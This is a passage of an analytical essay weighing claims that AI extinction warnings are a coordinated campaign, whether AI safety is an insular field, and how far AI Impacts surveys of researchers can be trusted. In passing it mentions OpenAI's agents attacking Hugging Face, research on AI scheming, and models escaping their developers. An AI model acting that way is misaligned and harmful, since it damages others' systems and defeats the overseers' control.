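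The post got more than 170 million views because a very large number of strangers thought its message was worth passing on, and the summer's break-ins had given them a reason to. Ten friends and a publicist can get a post started and put its author on television, but they can't account for that many views.

### Was Coxon planted?

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt but rejects the picture of a programmer who became alarmed by his own work. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) calls Coxon a long-time believer who entered the industry and then chose when to speak, with the support of an experienced network. Goertzel notes that 80,000 Hours has for years encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from inside.

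Parts of this are well supported. Before he worked in AI, Coxon lived at Newspeak House, a residential college in London for people interested in technology and politics, and he mixed with the rationalists, an online community that prizes careful reasoning and has long discussed AI risk. He had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, so he knew the argument for extinction risk years before he worked at an AI company. Goertzel also cites an interview with TIME in which Coxon said he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development.

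Goertzel has to infer the rest, and the profile gives reasons to doubt it. A former colleague at OpenAI called Coxon a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. A friend tried to persuade him to give up pretraining because it could endanger the world, but he carried on. He says he assumed governments would slow AI down if it became necessary. Goertzel could reply that an infiltrator would behave normally to avoid suspicion, but then no behaviour could count against the theory.

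Even without infiltration, Coxon's history matters to how people interpret his story. He had held the worry since his teens and became less willing to live with it, but many readers took him for an insider who had seen something new and changed his mind.

### A larger network

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, made the most ambitious version of the case on 29 October. It alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, and fitted most of the summer's events into it. According to the newspaper, they exploited the attack on Hugging Face, supported an open letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies on 28 July, produced the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, and arranged the media coverage of Coxon's resignation. It said these efforts had prepared the public for the essay Amodei published on 12 September.

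The newspaper's evidence is that the people involved have links to effective altruist employers, funders and discussion forums. If all the links are accurate, they show shared beliefs and funding. An old account on the Effective Altruism Forum is evidence of someone's interests, but not that they took orders from anyone. Other professions have similar links, and cardiologists, for example, also train at the same hospitals and apply to the same foundations.

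The open letter was joint publicity, and it named the two non-profits that had given it organisational support, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI.

The word "premeditated" is also too strong. Nobody in the alleged network could have known that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face, and the newspaper doesn't say that anyone did. Campaigners who expect an accident can prepare to respond quickly without having caused it. The plan would also have needed rival executives to cooperate. Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but according to L'ADN he had found the success of Coxon's post suspicious.

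The newsletter that supports Sacks is more careful in its claims about money. It says the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker associated with Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. People from both organisations were among the first to share Coxon's thread. The newsletter also lists $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, but it says the third early sharer is from the AI Policy Network, so whether that sum is relevant depends on how the two bodies are related.

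These figures come from the newsletter, and they matter less than its concession that "no document shows Tallinn directing a post." L'ADN likewise reports that no independent inquiry has established that there was a psychological operation. The evidence therefore supports joint publicity among people with shared beliefs and some shared funders, and they didn't disclose all of it at the time. It doesn't show that anyone secretly directed them.

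### Do AI companies profit from fear?

Critics who blame the AI companies usually suggest one of three motives. The simplest is hype. Undark writes that "doomsaying is great marketing." A machine said to be capable of ending the human race also sounds capable of doing a company's office work. *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an article published by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, also mentions attracting investors, and says that companies training large models have pushed governments to regulate their competitors heavily, including those that release models openly.

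The remaining motive is distraction. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that the AI industry fills public debate with possible future risks rather than casting doubt on present ones.

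Some AI companies publicly warn about extinction and ask for regulation, and critics infer that they do so for gain. The cigarette comparison is useful partly because it shows what stronger evidence would look like. In the cigarette case, historians can describe a meeting, a date and a decision. A similar record from an AI company, or testimony from an executive who had heard colleagues agree to exaggerate, would support the accusation much better than a guess about incentives does.

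Philip Ball argues in Prospect that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary people's understanding, and that the men now seem to believe it themselves. He says the public has learned from a century of stories about robots to respond with awe. Ball is describing shared belief rather than a plot, so evidence that Amodei is sincere would not refute him. His explanation suggests why people might accept the warnings too easily, but it doesn't identify an error in the argument behind them.

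The industry's divisions count against the idea that fear is simply good for business. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia have both argued against a broad slowdown. Their companies also make money from AI, so they should have the same reason to frighten people.

The accusation about regulation can explain the split, because rules may help the leading companies and hurt those trying to catch up. If a new law cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would lose 0.1% of it, while one with revenue of $100 million would lose half. The leader could well support such a law for selfish reasons. But Amodei has also asked for limits on how fast the most advanced models improve, which would hold back the leading companies. He might still gain if those limits spared Anthropic the expense of racing or stopped a rival from overtaking it,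 so his motives could be mixed.

### Alexander's three replies

On 15 October, Scott Alexander answered the accusations against the companies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He says that many debates about AI are hard to settle but this one isn't, because all the stories about corporate motives are "clearly false". He gives three reasons.

He first says that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He cites a 2024 survey of AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He also names Hinton and Bengio, and people who left companies and kept warning. Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

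This is a strong reply to the idea that people give warnings because a company pays them, though some details are imprecise. Alexander says that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023. More importantly, the reply does little to answer the accusation about donors. People who leave AI companies often join non-profits funded by effective altruists, so someone independent of OpenAI may still depend on Open Philanthropy. The survey is better evidence on this point, since most of the respondents had no company affiliation and the donors could hardly have recruited them all.

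Alexander also argues that the executives were worried long before they had companies. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Amodei, Yudkowsky and others discussed strategy for reducing the risk from superintelligence, and Alexander links to a 62-page record of the discussion. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he hoped organisations building AI would cooperate on safety.

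This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear to sell Claude. Anthropic may still have commercial reasons for its present statements, since a company can express a sincere belief when it suits its business. The same evidence also gives some support to the story about donors, because it puts Amodei in a small circle of people who were discussing the subject with Yudkowsky in 2013, as Weiss-Blatt would expect.

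Alexander's last reply is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". The timing in September gives this some support. L'ADN notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, at a valuation that might exceed $2 trillion, and that companies preparing to do so must be extremely careful about what they say. It was an odd time to tell investors that the technology might be getting beyond its developers' control. For the warnings to work as hype, investors would have to believe that AI is powerful but ignore the warning that nobody can control it.

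But companies sometimes do foolish things, so the foolishness of a plan is only modest evidence that nobody tried it. Helping to write rules that competitors can't afford to follow isn't foolish, so this reply works well against the accusation of hype but poorly against the one about regulation. Together, the three replies make it very hard to believe that companies invented the fear of extinction, but Alexander's evidence doesn't settle whether they use that fear to their advantage.

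### Money on both sides

Both stories involve Anthropic, because Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in it as well as leading donors to AI safety. According to the newsletter that supports Sacks, Tallinn led a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. A donor in this position might pay for warnings, persuade governments to regulate and then profit when the rules favour a company with a reputation for caution. Opponents of regulation make this accusation, and the conflict of interest deserves to be taken seriously.

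It could also make the warnings too mild. MIRI wants a ban on building superintelligence, which would probably destroy much of the value of an investment in Anthropic. Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that safety advocates are not trying to help the companies, but that there is "a real risk" that many are too cozy with them and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much. If he is right, people who fear extinction have at least as much reason to worry about the donors' shares as people who don't.

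AI companies and their allies also spend money on politics. The Inquirer describes "deep-pocketed" super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise unlimited sums. These ones want as few restrictions on the industry as possible, and they call the safety community "doomers". The newspaper doesn't say how much they have spent. Sacks, who left his White House post in March 2026, has since started a super PAC. The Stanford Review names Anthropic as the main funder of another political group, Public First.

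Comparing Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion with a super PAC's budget would be misleading, because her figure includes laboratory research and many years of grants. A fairer comparison would count only spending on publicity. The Future of Life Institute's planned media budget is $1.2 million a year, about 0.1 percent of her total.

OpenAI's Altman agreed in September that the industry should pace itself, but the Inquirer lists his company among the backers of groups that fight restrictions. This makes it harder to argue either that OpenAI frightens the public in order to get itself regulated or that Altman's statement fully describes what his company wants.

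Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, told the Inquirer that the money flowing to the opposing camps has polarised the field, so policymakers now treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist. Meanwhile, she says, AI's effects on civil rights get too little attention.

### When a motive matters

A warning is evidence to the extent that the speaker is more likely to give it if the danger is real. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a factory is unsafe. An engineer who works there would speak up 90% of the time if it were unsafe and 30% of the time if it weren't. If she speaks up, the listener should raise the estimate to 25%. A rival company's paid spokesman would call the factory unsafe in either case, so his statement should leave the estimate at 10%, though he may still be right.

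A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word. When OpenAI says a break-in was rare, outsiders can't inspect all its records, so it matters that the company sells the model. Motive matters much less when the evidence is public. Anyone can read Carlsmith's premises and judge them without knowing who paid his salary. Even then, readers have some reason to look for what a writer with a stake in the conclusion left out.

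A personal sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, and Pearl (2026), in *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, noted that Coxon had nothing to gain from hype about Anthropic because his shares were unvested. But sincere people can be mistaken, and they can also work together. Most successful campaigns consist of people who believe in them, and a commenter on Althouse's blog asked why anyone would expect a coordinated campaign to be different.

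Sceptics have financial interests too. Alexander points out that LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Sacks has been a technology investor for years. If financial interests disqualified people from speaking, few would be left on either side, and the public would still not know whether AI is dangerous.

Gary Marcus's distinction between reporting what colleagues believe and judging whether they are right applies here too. Coxon's honesty matters to his report that people who build AI are afraid of it. His answer to Fox counts against that report, but only a little, because Hubinger and other researchers publicly confirmed that they have this fear. The likelihood that AI will kill everyone by 2030 doesn't depend on Coxon's honesty or on whether he spoke to a publicist.

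## Whether the field is closed to outside criticism

A critic can call AI safety a bubble without believing that its experts are coordinating. Researchers who learn a subject from the same teachers, work alongside each other and rarely hear from anyone who disagrees may all accept a weak argument in good faith.

To test the claim, critics need a definition they can check. A field is a bubble to the extent that its members:

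- mostly cite and work with one another;
- publish outside peer review, in which independent specialists check a paper before it appears;
- depend on the same funders;
- rarely meet dissent from people who understand their arguments.

Every speciality does some of this. Heart surgeons, for example, mostly cite other heart surgeons, so a high score means little without a comparison to other fields. AI safety clearly depends on a few large donors, but the evidence on the other three points is more mixed.

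### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), computer scientists Roytburg and Miller measured the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as biased hiring software and intrusive surveillance. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the papers that used at least one of their safety or ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

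Roytburg and Miller found that about 83% of the collaborations they counted were between authors in the same field. But part of that figure comes from their method. An author's label depends on the keywords in their papers, so co-authors tend to get the same label because they share a paper. Two people who wrote two papers together and nothing else would always count as members of the same field. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random. Shuffling also removes this effect of shared papers, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83% is due to it.

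Their other results make the divide look smaller. About half of the authors on the map had keywords from both fields. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the pairs with one safety author and one ethics author. That is below the 21.5% they would expect by chance but above the 15% for pairs of ethics authors, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author.

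Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the fields fragile, because 58% of the shortest paths from one field to the other ran through the best-connected 1% of authors. With the field labels shuffled, the share was still 53%, so most of this concentration would be expected in any network with a few very well-connected people.

Roytburg and Miller's definition of AI safety also covers much more than the work of the AI safety community. It includes making chatbots less likely to produce harmful text, and many people who work on this may never think about extinction. The researchers and campaigners who worry mainly about catastrophe could be far more closed than these figures suggest, especially since the study left out work that appeared only as a preprint or blog post.

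### Who reads whom

Researchers can learn from critics without writing papers with them, so it also matters whether they read their critics' work. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 1,775 AI ethics papers from the field's two main conferences and 1,780 AI safety papers, including preprints from 35 research groups and individuals. They used a language model to score nearly all of the papers on how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas.

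Three quarters of the ethics papers never referred to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4% of all papers as "disengagement", which they define as a deliberate refusal to engage. Their evidence doesn't show that the papers' silence was deliberate, because the model could detect only that a paper didn't discuss the other field, not why. Someone who writes about detecting unusual inputs may have no reason to mention hiring discrimination.

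Only 163 papers went further, and the two fields did so differently.

| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects its framing outright | 26 | 6 |
| Takes up its concerns without engaging with its positions | 24 | 48 |
| Engages with its positions and connects the two fields' concerns | 21 | 38 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing, for example by arguing that fear of future catastrophe hides the harm AI already does. On these measures, AI ethics is at least as closed as AI safety. Safety papers referred to the other field more often, but most of those references were superficial, so they don't prove that safety researchers listen.

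The scores are rough. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the higher figures aren't an independent check. The broad pattern of little contact is more reliable than the exact counts.

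### The gap with computer security

Neither study measures the distance between AI safety and computer security, although that distance is more relevant to the charge that AI safety experts ignore established practice. Roytburg and Miller even told their language model to discard papers about protecting systems from traditional cyberattacks.

There is some indirect evidence of shared interests, though people can study the same subject without talking to each other. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's review of 383 papers, found that cybersecurity terms form one of the four main groups of terms in AI safety research, and it describes the field as a natural extension of traditional work on safe technology. Roytburg and Miller's filters also accepted 112 of 130 papers from a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

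People inside and outside the AI safety community can also use the same words for different things. To a bank's security team, "AI security" may mean preventing a customer from tricking the bank's chatbot into revealing someone else's account details. In the AI safety community, it often means stopping a foreign government from stealing a powerful model, or stopping the model from escaping its developers. In a meeting about AI security, each group could therefore think the other had missed the point.

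Their jobs also keep the two groups apart. A security manager is accountable for ransomware attacks and leaked customer records, and her employer is unlikely to fund work on superintelligence. She goes to security conferences and reads security blogs, so she may never see an argument posted on the Alignment Forum. An alignment researcher may never have had to keep a company's network running during an attack.

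AI safety and cybersecurity specialists seem to neglect each other's work. Rob T. Lee complained that a Senate briefing on AI's dangers included nobody from cybersecurity, while Marcus Hutchins told his readers to ignore the noise coming from AI labs. But the two fields share some methods, such as treating a model as malicious, and CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack. These examples show that some specialists in the two fields understand each other, but they don't show how common that is.

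### Publishing without reviewers

The narrower AI safety community publishes some of its research mainly on its own websites. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that authors can join the Alignment Forum only after earning the trust of existing members, and that working on alignment professionally isn't enough.

In 2023, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons researchers outside universities usually give for avoiding the main machine learning conferences and journals. They say they already work with everyone they want to talk to, don't know how to write papers for them, and are too busy. The first reason is close to an admission that the field is a bubble.

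The main defence is that peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years outside AI. Many other AI researchers release their papers before review, and some overworked reviewers now use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Commenters on a forum can give detailed criticism within days. But they choose which posts to read, and a forum for people who already worry about AI will attract few who reject the basic argument.

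*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas: online forums and career advice, forecasts, research papers, and prize competitions. Of these, only research papers normally go through peer review, and many AI safety papers don't.

A closed field can waste effort. Some researchers who study language models complain that newcomers from AI safety "rediscover" existing methods for examining a model's inner workings. A closed field can also mislead its members. The publication Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. People who hoped that apes could talk were quick to see meaning in their gestures, and people who fear rogue AI may likewise read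 too much into a model's behavior, particularly if all their colleagues share the fear.

Outsiders helped create the field's isolation. Krueger says that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone who wants to recruit them to a religion. Researchers who expected that reception had good reason to talk to each other instead. The field is now growing quickly, and applications to one training programme have risen about twentyfold in three years. The newcomers may bring new opinions or simply learn the existing ones.

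Company secrecy also keeps outsiders away, but it may make the danger look smaller. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for anything unflattering. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety work. Transformer still published an article this critical of the community, which is some evidence that the funding doesn't prevent dissent. Members also criticise each other. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the recent surge of work on models' inner workings "misguided" and blamed it partly on the views of Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers. But that dispute was about how to make AI safe, and an outsider who doubts that AI could cause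 extinction raises a more basic question.

### The standards that are said to be missing

Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment researchers need stricter rules of evidence than other AI researchers, because they have to show that a system won't do something terrible, rather than that it usually does something useful. In most AI research, a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time is excellent, but that success rate isn't good enough if the other 0.1% includes a catastrophe.

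Navaie identifies five gaps between ordinary AI research and what alignment needs:

- Researchers test average performance more than the worst case.
- They often release data and code late or not at all.
- Other teams seldom check their results.
- They rarely put numbers on what they don't know.
- They get little credit for finding each other's mistakes.

The proposed code has eight principles. Researchers would have to publish their plans in advance, report failures as well as successes, match the strength of their claims to the evidence, and keep data and models available for later checks. They would also have to let an independent team try to disprove any major result, arrange hostile testing, and maintain a list of uncertainties. The paper describes the final principle inconsistently, in one part as separating speculation from fact and in another as explaining how a result bears on decisions.

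Navaie accepts that some details are too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Researchers could remove those details, show them only to approved outsiders, or release them later, but they would have to say publicly what they were withholding and why. This would let outsiders challenge a claim without giving everyone instructions for misuse.

In a pilot study, Navaie looked for signs of good practice in ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial tests, and nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie alone coded the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share of independently checked papers could be as high as 28%. The result suggests that alignment researchers don't yet meet the higher standard their own warnings call for. It doesn't show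 that they are worse than other AI researchers, because the pilot included no ordinary AI papers and, as Navaie says, independent replication is uncommon throughout AI.

A separate audit of eight influential papers scored each principle as absent (0), partly met (1) or met (2). All four groups of papers scored zero for full reporting and for keeping a structured account of uncertainty. Navaie says independent verification was also near zero throughout, but the averages given for the groups range from 0 to 1. Navaie admits that doing the audit in-house is a weakness and plans to correct this with outside coders.

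Any company that adopted the code alone would take on extra work while its rivals moved faster. Navaie suggests that conferences make the checks a condition of acceptance, and that funders reserve 5% to 10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute important claims. Donors who fear extinction could fund such attempts now, and their willingness to do so would be a good test of how much they want criticism.

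### How many opinions a crowd contains

Agreement within an insular field is weaker evidence because people who rely on the same sources are likely to make the same mistakes. A hundred doctors may agree on a diagnosis because each examined the patient, or because they all read the same faulty scan. In the second case, asking another hundred doctors who read that scan would add little evidence.

Statisticians can estimate how much agreement is worth. Suppose each person's estimate misses the truth by a random amount with variance *v*, a measure of how large the errors usually are. Averaging *n* independent estimates reduces the variance to *v*/*n*. If the errors have an average correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The group is then only as informative as this number of independent people:

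*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.5, the answer is 100/50.5, or about 2.

| People | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

As the group grows, the effective number approaches but never exceeds 1/*r*. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand worried researchers are hardly more informative than ten. But adding one equally well-informed person whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise the effective number from about two to about three, so one careful review by an outsider can add more information than hundreds of extra signatures from inside a community.

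Nobody has measured the correlation for AI safety, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Shared training, donors and friends suggest it is well above zero. The community's estimates of extinction risk range from about 10% to over 90%, which shows that its members don't simply copy one another's figures. But the estimates could vary that widely and still all be too high.

The same correction applies to the sceptics. If thirty of them had errors with a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 1.9 independent people, almost the same as a hundred worried researchers at that correlation. The public could then learn almost nothing about who was right from a headcount of 100 to 30.

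Sceptics might deserve a smaller discount because they object to different premises. Pinker doubts that intelligence brings unlimited power, while LeCun expects designers to stay in control. But people can give different reasons and still share an assumption, such as that AI will resemble earlier technologies. For example, Pinker and Marcus both emphasised GPT-3's blunders, and anyone who counted this as two separate opinions would have been too confident.

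The formula corrects the value of a headcount, not the value of an argument.

### What Bruce Schneier signed

One way to find independent support for the AI safety community's warnings is to look for endorsements from outsiders. Bruce Schneier, who described the security mindset that AI safety writers later borrowed, signed the extinction statement in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety announced the statement under a headline about the "Risk of Extinction from AI" and called its supporters a "historic coalition". A reader could easily have concluded that one of the best-known computer security experts thought AI might kill everyone.

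On 1 June, two days after the announcement of the statement he had signed, Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He had taken the statement to mean that society should spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he considered a very low bar. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and added that he should learn not to sign group statements.

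He signed a single sentence, and his signature didn't show how likely he thought extinction was or which part of the sentence had persuaded him.

Schneier's signature therefore shouldn't count as a vote for a high risk. But he may have been unusual, and his explanation doesn't show how many others read the statement as he did. He agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan that most signatories believed runaway AI was still a long way off, but they were guessing about other people's opinions.

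The episode is also slight evidence against the idea that the field is closed. A leading security specialist signed a statement coordinated by an AI safety organisation, published his disagreement with its wording within days, and found some common ground with Narayanan, a critic of the extinction argument.

Missing signatures are just as hard to interpret. No leader of Meta signed in 2023, which could mean that Meta's leaders thought the danger was small, disliked the wording or had commercial reasons to stay silent. To learn what people believe, a researcher has to define the event and the period, and ask each person for a probability before that person sees anyone else's answer.

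## What surveys of AI researchers show

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers about extinction risk since 2016. It contacts people who have published at leading AI venues, whether or not they have shown an interest in extinction. Its surveys are therefore the best evidence on whether the fear extends beyond the AI safety community. AI Impacts is not neutral (its blog offers to explain why AI is a "doom-risk"), so its questions and the mix of people who chose to answer them deserve close scrutiny.

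### The 2024 answers

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, the month Coxon resigned. Its announcement was titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five large conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

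The main question covers more than extinction. In the 2023 wording, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI Impacts asked how likely progress in AI was to lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. In 2024 the median answer was 10%, and the mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large numbers.

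Across the three versions of the question that AI Impacts asked, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. Scott Alexander relied on this result to argue that experts outside the AI companies are just as worried as those inside. The result shows that many outsiders are worried, but it can't show that they are equally worried, because AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less at the venues from which it recruited.

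The answers also vary widely. A quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less, while another quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania writes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that people can generally trust an expert consensus, but he takes these numbers as evidence that the field "can't agree on anything". One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same response, since either is far too high. Both points seem right. The survey can't establish the probability, but most of the answers are well above what a safety engineer would tolerate.

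In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of the researchers thought that AI able to outperform people at every task was more likely to have good results than bad ones. Nearly half of that group still put the chance of an extremely bad result at 5% or more.

### Did concern double?

AI Impacts keeps most of its questions the same, so it is possible to compare the four surveys.

| Survey | Researchers | Median chance of the worst outcome | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task |
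|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 and 2022 medians come from a question about "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example. The later two come from the question about extinction or disempowerment.

The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small shift in answers can make the median jump. For example, if 48% of researchers answer 10% or more and nearly everyone else answers 5% or less, the median is 5%. If just three in every hundred researchers then move from 5% to 10%, the median becomes 10%.

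Concern about extinction may have risen between the two surveys, but "doubled in a year" would be a poor summary. In 2023, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents already gave a chance of 10% or more on the three extinction questions, depending on the wording, according to IFLScience. The two surveys also reached different people, so a change in who answered could account for some of the increase.

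The survey's main question sets no deadline, so the answers give only limited support to the warnings of 2026. Hubinger's figure of over 10% is for the next decade, and Coxon wrote about the end of this decade, but a researcher who answers 10% may be thinking of 2080. As a group, the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2042. The survey therefore supports Coxon's claim that many people in AI are afraid, but it doesn't support his date.

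The researchers answered 19 months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and 21 months before Coxon's post, so the September publicity can't have influenced their answers either.

### The nine in ten who didn't answer

If the 1,489 researchers were a random sample, the 51% would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. But they chose to answer, and a large sample doesn't correct for that.

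The most cautious approach is to assume nothing about the people who didn't respond. If *r* is the response rate and *s* is the share of respondents who hold a view, the share of everyone invited who holds it is between *rs*, if none of the nonrespondents agree, and *rs* + (1 − *r*), if all of them do. In the 2024 survey, the response rate was 10% and the share of respondents was 51%, so the share of everyone invited could be anywhere from 5.1% to 95.1%.

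The survey alone doesn't establish that most AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. But about 760 published researchers gave that answer, which sets a lower limit on how many hold this view, whatever the others believe.

The extremes are also hard to believe. The true share would be 5.1% only if every worried researcher who received the email answered it and only about one in nineteen of the rest did. It is more useful to assume that worried researchers were *k* times as likely to answer as the others. If *s* is the worried share of respondents, the true share is then *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*)).

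| Worried researchers' likelihood of answering, compared with the others' | Share of all those invited who would give 10% or more |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |

Even if worried researchers were three times as likely as others to answer the survey, about a quarter of published AI researchers would still put the risk at 10% or more. That view would no longer be typical of the field, but it would be far too common to be confined to a closed circle.

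Nobody knows the real value of *k*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* checked the 2023 survey for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. That is reassuring about the characteristics that could be observed, but it doesn't rule out a difference in opinion, because the survey has no record of what non-respondents think about extinction.

AI Impacts pays its survey participants, which may reduce self-selection by opinion. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum discussion of the 2023 results, argued that people who answer for the money are less likely to be taking part because of their opinions, and thought payment might attract more academics and junior staff. Publicity about earlier surveys could also have encouraged people who were already worried to take part, but the commenter wasn't sure the effect would run in that direction, and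 sceptics tired of headlines about doom also have a reason to answer.

Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. When researchers asked the audience an adapted version of the question before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean in the 2023 survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists other possible reasons for the gap, including different wording and more than two years of progress in AI. But people who choose to attend such an event are clearly an unusual group. Emailing 20,000 published researchers is a much better way to find a sample, even if most of them don't reply.

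### What a change of wording does

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey for its links to effective altruism and for framing the question around extinction. Asking for the probability of an event suggests that the event is worth considering, and a researcher who has never thought about it may write 5% only because 0% seems arrogant.

AI Impacts has a partial answer, because it also asked people to divide 100% among several outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. In 2023, 38% of researchers gave at least 10% to the extremely bad outcome, somewhat fewer than the 41% to 51% who did so when asked directly. But AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* notes that Zhang and colleagues had found a median of 2% with a similar question, compared with its own 5%.

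The forecasts about timing are another reason to distrust precise numbers. In 2024 AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave even odds by 2042. When it asked when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. AI Impacts doesn't know why it is 56 years later. If different wording can shift a forecast by half a century, it could also shift an estimate of extinction risk from 10% to 3%.

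People's answers may also depend on how they expect governments to respond. Someone who expects a ban on dangerous AI might answer 2%, even though he thinks the chance would be 40% without one. Another reader of Hanania's article made this point and added that citing such a low estimate as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake. The Harvard researchers added the word "unimpeded" to their version of the question, which may have raised their audience's answers.

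### Tools and agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed fewer people but went further into their reasons. He ran the survey while on a fellowship for AI safety research in Cambridge. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors from a large machine learning conference, and 111 replied, again about 10%. His definition of an expert was generous, requiring only a year of professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom had been on the same fellowship.

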